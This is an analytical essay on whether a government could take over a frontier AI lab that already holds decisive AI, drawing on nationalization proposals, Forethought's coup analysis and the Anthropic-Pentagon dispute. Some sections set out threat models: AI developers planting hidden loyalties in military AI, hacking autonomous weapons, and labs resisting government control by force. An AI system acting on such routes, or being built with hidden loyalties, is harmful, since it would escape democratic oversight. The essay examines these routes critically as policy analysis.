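# Could a government still take over an AI lab that already holds decisive AI?

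## What a late takeover would mean

A few private companies, known as frontier AI labs, build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability anywhere. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Governments buy from these labs and have begun to supervise them, but they do not run them. Many forecasters expect a state takeover once governments grasp what the technology can do in war and espionage. In a state takeover, a government gains the final say over a lab's most capable systems, whether or not it owns the company.

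Such forecasts tend to assume that the state wins once it decides to act. That is a fair assumption for an ordinary company, but a shakier one for a late takeover, in which the government tries to take over a lab only after the lab has acquired decisive capability. Decisive capability means AI strong enough to settle a contest for power, in this case the contest between the lab and its own government over who controls the AI.

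The United States is the main example, both because the leading labs are there and because China's government already steers its AI companies through licensing, procurement and party channels. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the danger in China is that the government gradually steers too much, while Washington may leave its labs alone until a crisis forces it to intervene in a rush and improvise the legal basis.

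### What a government would be taking

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until an AI model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Because the weights are stored in files that can be copied, they are the easiest part of a lab for a government to seize or a spy to steal. But a government that took only the weights would find that they lose value quickly. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) says that a frontier model depreciates in a matter of months, because a newer one soon appears.

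Running the weights takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Data centres are physical sites that soldiers can occupy. But labs rent much of this hardware from cloud companies, so a government may have to deal with those companies rather than the lab. That can help the government. When US officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, public reporting suggested that Amazon's cloud division had alerted them to a possible way round the model's safeguards, according to The Cairo Review.

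A government can also classify the lab's written research (code, training methods and experimental results), demand copies of it or claim the intellectual property. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists all three options among possible US controls.

A lab's staff are harder to take over than its property. A government can require security clearances, restrict foreign travel, bar former employees from working for rival states, and offer people government jobs. Cheng and Katzke note that it would have to conscript researchers to assign them to its own project without their consent, a policy they call unprecedented. Even conscription would only ensure that researchers show up. Much of what makes a research team productive is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and officials therefore cannot seize as property.

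A government would also have to deal with the lab's customers and owners. It can forbid sales to particular buyers or make itself the sole distributor, but it cannot make a foreign customer, such as a bank in Frankfurt, keep its subscription. Existing law handles shares most easily, since governments have bought companies before, but some frontier labs are divisions of much larger firms. Cheng and Katzke point out that Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion in 2024 and had tightly integrated their AI labs with the rest of the business. Buying the whole parent company is financially implausible, and separating the lab from it would be slow and messy.

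### From reporting duties to ownership

Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" to mean growing state control over labs that remain privately owned. They sort the available measures into thirteen sets, each ranging from ordinary regulation towards full command. The table below regroups a selection of these measures by how much control they give the government.

| Degree of control | What the government gains | Measures Cheng and Katzke list | Precedents they cite |
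|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what the lab is building | Disclosure of large training runs; live data on usage and incidents | The enforcement division of the US financial regulator |
| Guaranteed access | The chance to test and use models early | Early access to models and results; officials stationed permanently in the lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Control of releases | A veto over who may use a model, and for what | Licences for particular uses; approval of major customers; a government agency as sole distributor | Arms export licences; federal management of uranium |
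| Direction of research | A say in what the lab builds next | Approval before large training runs; a joint management committee; seats on the board | The War Industries Board; the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Ownership | Legal title to some or all of the company | A minority stake; a "golden share" with a veto; a majority; a full buyout | General Motors in 2009; the railway Conrail in 1976 |

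The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation for the United States, from visibility to conditional permission to "operational integration", in which labs run classified development streams and the government directs part of their capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these three stages disappoint, or after a crisis.

Governments can adopt a stronger form of control without having a weaker one in place. A 2023 executive order required developers of large models to report safety-test results, and the US government dropped it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Yet by June 2026, without that reporting rule, the government was using a stronger form of control, holding back the release of individual models.

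Cheng and Katzke think total nationalization, the transfer of whole labs to government ownership, is possible but not the most likely outcome. They argue that policymakers would fear losing the speed that competition brings, that the legal and political resistance would be enormous, and that the state could probably meet its security aims with lighter measures. These points are sensible in normal times, but they are weaker when a government believes a rival is months from a war-winning system, because it might then accept the drawbacks.

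The bigger problem for a late takeover is that nearly every measure on the list depends on the company complying, or on courts and officials being able to make it comply. A reporting duty does little if the lab files false reports and the inspectors cannot tell. The list is a good guide to what a state might demand, but it doesn't cover what happens if the lab is strong enough to refuse.

### Why the final say matters more than legal title

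People in this debate use terms inconsistently. In June 2026, R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes nationalization in any form, used "soft" nationalization to refer instead to government equity stakes and profit-sharing. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own 50 percent of large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for some time before that, according to Fortune (2026).

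A stake of that kind might bring the Treasury a great deal of money but leave the company in control of the AI. A minority shareholder cannot order a company to hand over its model weights. But the government can control a good deal without owning a stake. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to cut off Fable, and OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two episodes as evidence that a nominally voluntary testing programme was really a licensing regime.

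The government could take much more control without owning the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct some private production for national defence, might allow the government to reserve so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the AI companies, but the companies could no longer do their main work. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether the government could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

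The gap between legally owning a lab and controlling it is widest when the takeover comes late. Legal ownership depends on other people enforcing it. If the lab can resist enforcement, ownership matters less than who holds the access credentials, whose instructions the AI follows, and who can switch it off. A government might own every share and still need an engineer to give it access to the system. A takeover can reasonably be considered complete when officials can make the system do something the lab's leaders oppose, and stop it from doing something those leaders want.

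As of December 2026, the United States falls well short of that. The labs are privately owned, and the government influences their releases through a "voluntary" framework that it had not made public as of October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Six companies have promised a White House task force that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but this pledge is also voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Congress is considering three bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

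### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a full government takeover comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, and he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence.

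He puts most weight on security. A private company probably could not stop China from stealing the weights if China made it a top priority, and he thinks this alone is enough to require a government project. He also wants a sane chain of command. Societies have decided that elected governments should control the military, and superintelligence would be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence. On safety, he doubts that competing companies would slow down when they should, or that regulators could keep up when the situation changes every week. Someone must also hold an alliance of democracies together and stop hostile states from building superintelligence, and companies cannot do either.

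Aschenbrenner does not think any of this requires literal nationalization. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture into which the labs merge more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He regards the project as inevitable and sees the open question as when the government will act.

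Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He also finds it quite plausible that, if private labs build superintelligence, individual chief executives could "literally coup the US government". He adds in a footnote that they would not need their employees' cooperation, because AI would by then have automated most of the jobs. If both claims are right, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the government before it has acted. Aschenbrenner says that acting late would lead to chaos and the theft of secrets and weights, but he does not say why a chief executive with that much power would give way. He writes that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, of course the federal government would step in. Perhaps it would, but it might still fail to get control of the lab.

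He could reply that the dangerous period never arrives, because on his timetable the state's project is under way by 2027 or 2028, before AI starts rapidly improving itself by 2028 or 2029. But that margin of about a year looks thin given the history he cites. He recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard blamed official sluggishness for delaying the American atomic bomb by at least a year, and that a US committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941.

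The atomic precedent also differs because a lab facing a late takeover would already have what the government wanted. In 1939 the scientists needed the government. Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his experiments after months of waiting, and no private laboratory had a bomb or the means to build one. The government could act late because nobody else had the weapon when it finally stepped in. The same goes for Covid, Aschenbrenner's other example of a slow and then enormous response.

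### Preventing, delaying and setting terms

A lab "resisting" a takeover could mean any of three outcomes, which need separate answers. The hardest to achieve is prevention, where the government never gains the final say. The lab would have to hold out indefinitely against a state with courts, police and an army, and enough of the people it relies on would have to go along with it.

Delaying a takeover takes much less than preventing one. A lawsuit, a slow handover, or officials' reluctance to lose a service they use every day might be enough. The value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war between states. If a lab's AI is improving fast enough to gain that kind of lead over anything the government has, a few months in court could let the lab prevent the takeover altogether. But Schneier on Security puts open-source and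 Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leaders. If they catch up while a lab holds off the government for half a year, the lab may have no advantage left to protect.

Finally, a lab might set terms, giving the government its way on some things and keeping others, such as its ownership, its leadership or a right to refuse certain uses. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over limits of this kind, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A lab could set terms even if it were weaker than the state, as long as the state preferred a bargain to a fight. The defence-contractor arrangement that Aschenbrenner expects would be such a bargain, since the lab would still have private owners and there would be a contract to negotiate.

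## When an AI capability is decisive against a government

The idea that a lead in AI might be decisive owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let whoever has it dominate the world. World domination is a sensible test for Bostrom's question, which was whether the first project to build superintelligence could settle humanity's future on its own. It is much too demanding a test for a dispute between a company and its own government, because a lab does not have to defeat China to keep control of its model weights, and may not have to defeat anyone.

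### Dominating the world, defeating a government, or costing it too much

A lab would pass Bostrom's domination threshold if it could impose its will on every state at once, including those with nuclear weapons. It would pass a lower one, the defeat threshold, if it could overpower or displace its own government.

How much lower the defeat threshold is depends on the country. A lab in a small state with a few thousand soldiers might be able to defeat that state and still be helpless against its neighbours. For an American lab the gap is narrower, because whoever controls the US government also controls the world's strongest armed forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that if rapid AI progress gave one country extreme dominance over the others, the leaders of a successful coup there could end up controlling the rest of the world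 too.

The cost threshold is the easiest to meet. A lab meets it if the government would lose more from a takeover than it would gain from controlling the lab. Any lab able to defeat its government would also meet this threshold, but a lab without weapons can meet it too, if officials decide to settle for less than a takeover because of the likely disruption, the lawsuits and the risk of ending up with a system that nobody can operate.

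As a rough formula, a government that calculates coolly attempts a takeover only if

p × V − C > D

where V is the value of controlling the lab's AI, p is the chance that the attempt delivers that control, C is the cost of the attempt, and D is the value of the best deal the government could get without one. Suppose control is worth 100 to the government, an attempt costs 30 and has a 60 percent chance of working, and the lab is offering terms worth 40. The attempt is then worth 30 on average, so the government should take the deal. If the chance of success were 75 percent, the attempt would be worth 45 and the government should go ahead. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a lab that would probably lose a takeover fight could still avoid one.

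The cost threshold also moves, because V includes whatever harm officials think they are preventing. Evidence that the lab could overthrow them would raise V faster than anything else. It would also lower D, since a deal with a company that might stage a coup next year is not worth much. So a lab might go through a period, after takeover becomes hard but before it becomes impossible, when officials are frightened enough to accept almost any loss to stop it and it is not yet strong enough to win. A lab is probably safest from takeover when officials find it useful and do not fear it.

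In a late takeover, AI is decisive against a government if it leads officials who want the final say to accept something less. Officials' beliefs about the AI matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government might give in to a bluff if it overrates a lab's AI, or send in marshals and meet unexpected resistance if it underrates it.

### How software would turn into force

A model running in a data centre cannot occupy a building or arrest a minister, so to pass the defeat threshold, a lab would have to use its AI to gain control of weapons, or of the people and machines that carry them. Forethought's April 2025 report analyses in detail how that could happen. It concerns AI far beyond anything that existed at the time, able to outperform the top human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, cyberattack, weapons development and the control of military equipment.

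Forethought argues that such AI is dangerous when access to it is exclusive, because if everyone had it, different groups could keep each other in check. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them, and they would probably keep the ones best at hacking or weapons research off the market for much longer. Security rules might shut most employees out of those models while the chief executive kept full access. One person could then have better help with strategy, hacking and weapons design than any general or minister. The strategic advice would be the easiest to use because it needs no hardware. It could help a leader choose allies, plan political campaigns and spot weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

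Gaining physical force is harder, and the route depends on how far the armed forces have automated. If they have replaced many soldiers with autonomous drones and robots, an attacker with far better cyber skills than anyone else might disable some of those machines and take control of others. Forethought also warns that a developer could give AI systems hidden loyalties to its own leaders before the armed forces adopt them. If the armed forces have not automated, a lab would need its own weapons. Today nobody can raise a private army without many people noticing, but AI that could run both the research and the factories would need few human workers, so fewer people could reveal the plan. A company that already dominated industry might convert its factories to make weapons once the government challenged it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company and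 the company's head responds with drones.

These routes all start with a difficult step. Forethought judged in 2025 that military systems were not autonomous or common enough for hacking to make a coup possible. Secret rearmament would require many capable robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

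However, a lab would not have to match the whole army. Coups have succeeded with tiny forces. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explained why in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who preferred the old government stand aside, because each thinks the others have accepted the new one. Davidson suggested that plotters who controlled 10 percent of an automated army might succeed if the other 90 percent did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

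This logic helps a general more than a chief executive. The ten soldiers in Ghana belonged to the army, so people could believe the army was behind them. A technology company that announced it had replaced the government would start with no troops, and nearly everyone would expect it to lose. Police officers, data-centre staff and the lab's own engineers would tend to obey an official order because they expected others to. Davidson notes that military coups are very rare in mature democracies, and that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law. Automation would weaken that protection only to the extent that machines replaced soldiers who would have refused to break it.

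A lab that used force to block a lawful takeover would be carrying out a coup, even if its leaders had no wish to govern. A company whose drones turned back federal agents carrying a valid order would have put itself beyond the reach of the courts, Congress and the president. Forethought expects people who attempt AI-enabled coups to offer legal and moral arguments, as earlier plotters did. The lab's leaders might say that the president was abusing his power, and they might be right. But a company can challenge an unlawful order in court, or openly refuse to do the work, without weapons.

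### The estimate of 5 to 50 billion AI workers

According to a diagram in Forethought's report, a single AI project might command the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion human workers by 2030, compared with a world population of a little over 8 billion.

The calculation starts with the computing power that a leading project could afford by 2030. Forethought divides this by the computing power needed to match one human brain to get the number of copies the project could run, which is 1 to 10 billion in the diagram. It then multiplies the number of copies by almost five, because each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year while the average American worker works about 1,800.

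The division is the weak point because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Forethought uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a factor of 10,000. A footnote in the report gives an equally wide range for the workforce, from 5 million to 50 billion. The table below reconstructs the two ends of that range, which are consistent with each other if the project can run about 10²³ operations per second.

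| Step | If a brain's work takes a lot of computing | If it takes little |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second to match one brain | 10¹⁷ | 10¹³ |
| Copies the project could run | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Hours worked, compared with a person | About 5 times | About 5 times |
| Equivalent human workers | 5 million | 50 billion |

So 5 to 50 billion is only the top of the range, and it holds only if human-level work takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second or fewer.

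The whole range also depends on AI getting as much useful thinking out of each operation by 2030 as the brain does. The brain is a convenient yardstick, but there is no particular reason why AI should match it in that year. The project would also have to keep adding data centres at great expense, and devote its computing power to this workforce when it might want the same chips for training its next model or serving paying customers.

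Finally, the estimate treats an hour of AI work as equal to an hour of human work. Forethought thinks this may be too cautious because the AI would be more skilled than most people. Forethought cites research in which outstanding workers were 25 times as productive as the median. But the estimate could also be too high, because a billion copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and many jobs do not go faster with more workers.

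Even the low end, 5 million tireless experts, would be a serious advantage. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, across every field, so the AI experts could well outnumber everyone now doing military research. The lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do 30 working days' thinking in one day. In a legal fight with the government, that speed might be more useful than billions of slower copies.

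But the estimate covers only labour, and a lab would need physical force to defeat a state. It also leaves out production time. AI might design a better drone in an hour, but a factory would still have to obtain the parts, build the drones and test them. And all the AI workers would stop at once if somebody cut the power to their data centres.

### What close rivals change

Whether a lab's AI is decisive depends on how it compares with the best AI the government can get elsewhere. If officials can rent a comparable model from a competitor, it could help them find and fix security flaws the lab might exploit, check the lab's software for tampering, and predict what the lab might do next. The lab would have a decisive advantage only in areas where no rival's AI could do the same work for the government.

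That assumes the rivals are willing to help. If each company feared being taken over next, several might refuse to cooperate at the same time, leaving the government with no alternative supplier. Their joint refusal might not last long, since each company could gain customers and staff from a competitor's downfall.

The leading labs may not stay close in capability. Forethought reports that the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year, which drives out smaller companies. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, so less wealthy groups can often copy a frontier capability a year or two later. One dataset of the most expensive models includes only four groups from 2000 to 2020 but more than twenty after that. Forethought still expects the number of frontier projects to shrink because costs are rising, governments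 might merge projects, and AI that automates AI research could put one lab far ahead of the rest.

Automated research is the most important of these for a late takeover, because it could make a short lead matter much more. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Forethought compares this to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart. A rival four months behind would then be badly outclassed, and so would a government that relied on the rival's model. The estimate leaves a 60 percent chance of slower progress, in which case a rival four months behind might still be able to help the government.

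### Where the labs stand in December 2026

No lab passes the defeat threshold today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close competitors, none of them has armed forces, and when the US government ordered restrictions on Fable in June 2026, Anthropic complied. It is harder to say whether any lab passes the cost threshold, because that depends on how much the government would lose by disrupting that lab.

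The products on sale are an unreliable guide to how strong the leading labs are, because for years these labs have had better models that they have not released. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, and OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 but had not released it by April 2025. A government that judges a lab by its public models is therefore some months out of date. But officials seem to know something about the labs' unreleased work, since the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 to pause their cryptography research.

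AI research is only partly automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much the company's coding agents contribute to its research. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that the agents finished without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

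Agents' success varies a lot with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they do well at monitoring training runs but fail about three-quarters of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI itself says that humans are still central to AI development. A success rate of 46 percent per task is also far from automating 46 percent of research. If a project required five such tasks in a row and any failure stopped it, agents would complete it unaided only about 2 percent of the time.

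For now, the process depends on people, and a lab whose researchers walked out would slow down sharply. But the success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. If progress continues at anything like that pace, a judgement about how much a lab depends on its staff could be out of date before a government had finished acting on it.

### Slow institutions and fast research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more basic reason to doubt that a lab could suddenly become stronger than a state. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that how soon the effects arrive depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as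 Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

Applied to a late takeover, the argument is that armies are unlikely to hand their weapons over to AI in a single year, because they have to test equipment, argue over contracts and retrain their people, much as new drugs have to go through clinical trials. Until that happens, a lab has few autonomous weapons to hack. To build its own, the lab would need land, permits, machine tools and suppliers, which all involve other organisations that work at their usual pace.

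Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI research will automate itself as fast as some forecasters think. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If that gap persists, the leading lab will still need human researchers, and its rivals will have time to catch up.

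The main reply is that a lab can automate its own research without waiting for the rest of society. Forethought points out that executives have wide latitude over how they run their companies and that few obstacles would stop them from automating AI development. This has already begun at Anthropic, where, according to *When AI builds itself*, staff went from copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. The next step would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This prospect worries people inside the labs. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and wants mandatory safety rules. If self-improvement takes off, a lab could go from a small lead to an enormous one before any outside institution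 had changed.

This reply is convincing for what a lab can do with software alone, such as research, hacking and strategic planning, but much less so for weapons and factories. AI might eventually speed those up too, and Forethought warns that an army afraid of losing a war could rush to deploy autonomous systems. Even so, a lab would probably be able to outthink its government well before it could defeat it militarily. Slow institutions therefore make the defeat threshold much harder to reach.

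They do less to protect the state at the cost threshold, because the government is a slow institution too. It would have to find the legal authority for a takeover, agree on a plan and recruit people who understand the lab's systems, all while the lab's research continued. Its own departments would also be slow to change their habits. An agency that took three years to build a lab's model into its daily work is unlikely to replace it within two weeks.

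## When the state depends on the lab's systems

If the government already relies on a lab's AI, the lab can make a takeover damaging to the government even without weapons. Officials may prefer to tolerate the lab rather than lose a system they use every day. How well this protects the lab depends on how long the government would need to replace the system and how much it would lose in the meantime.

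### Replacement time and hold-up

In the earlier invented example, a takeover attempt was worth 30 to the government after losses of 30, so the government did better by accepting the lab's terms, which were worth 40. Suppose those losses come entirely from disruption, because the government loses 5 for each month without the lab's systems and needs six months to replace them. If a rival's model could replace them after one month, the losses would fall to 5, the attempt would be worth 55, and the government would go ahead. The lab's AI is equally useful in both cases, but it protects the lab only if replacing it takes a long time.

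A useful supplier may have little power over its customer. An army can't fight without fuel, but if it can buy from several refineries, it doesn't have to take orders from any of them. A supplier is irreplaceable only if nobody else can do the job well enough by the time the customer needs it.

A supplier can become hard to replace even if it was one of many when the government chose it. Once an agency has connected a model to its databases, tested its security and trained staff to use it, the agency would have to redo much of that work for a new supplier. The existing supplier can then demand better terms, up to the point where switching would be cheaper. Economists call this hold-up. The supplier also comes to depend on the agency, since it has usually built things that only this customer wants, such as a model for classified work. The economist Oliver Williamson called this shift from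 open competition to mutual dependence the "fundamental transformation".

### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

The best evidence on how this works with AI comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, in March 2025. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

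Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Claude's uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude also ran inside Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses to analyse intelligence data.

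Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts.

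Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

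Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. They make more sense if the choice between them depends on how long it would take to replace Claude. A government can expel a supplier if it can replace it quickly, but otherwise has to compel it to stay.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI had a deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed were "safety theater".

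The Pentagon could not stop using Claude that day, so Trump allowed it six months. Those months were Anthropic's best opportunity to exploit the Pentagon's dependence, and Trump seems to have seen the danger, because he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. But Amodei had already promised a smooth transition, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. The dispute therefore shows what happens when a government expels a cooperative supplier, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen with a lab that was able and willing to cut the government off.

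### What officials kept using

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly still ran Claude. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in the town of Minab. A company that can't see how a customer uses its product can't easily enforce conditions on that use.

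During a war, the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's products. In March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove them. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 10 September it had moved about 90 percent of the work off Anthropic's products, and it had moved Maven "months ago", Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the process had ended. The Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August, but Claude was embedded in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story.

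It is harder to tell what the military lost in those months. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. But Palantir sells Maven, and Michael had recommended treating Anthropic as a risk, so neither had much reason to admit problems.

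An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Staff who use AI only in a separate chat window can change supplier fairly easily, but switching will be harder once agents work in an agency's inboxes, databases and planning tools.

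Officials also showed interest in Anthropic's newer technology while they were removing the old. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos at around that time. If the reports are right, the NSA wanted a model from a company that the rest of the Pentagon was expelling, presumably because no competitor offered an equivalent for cyber work. It is unclear whether the NSA's use of Mythos ended with the general withdrawal in October.

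However, Mythos did not get Anthropic off the blacklist. The company briefed officials on the model before its release and spent heavily on helping to secure critical software, at no cost to its national-security customers. Amodei had talks with the White House in April that the company called productive. Yet in September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Some parts of the government evidently needed Anthropic more than others did, and the Pentagon, which had broken with the company, did not have to lift the blacklist.

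### The court cases

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both suits on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early decision | 26 March: suspended the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
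| Main decision | 27 August: designation and wider bans unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Ruling still in effect after the Washington decision | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had first justified the designation by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In court it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Lin also noted that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, just after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

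The Washington majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That could happen without any interference from the company, if training had taught the model to refuse certain requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

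Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

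Even a complete victory in court would not put Claude back into the Pentagon's systems, because Lin's March order left the department free to choose other suppliers. She repeated in August that nobody disputed this right. Courts can limit how harshly a government treats a supplier it no longer wants, but they can't make the government depend on that supplier again.

### SpaceX in 2025

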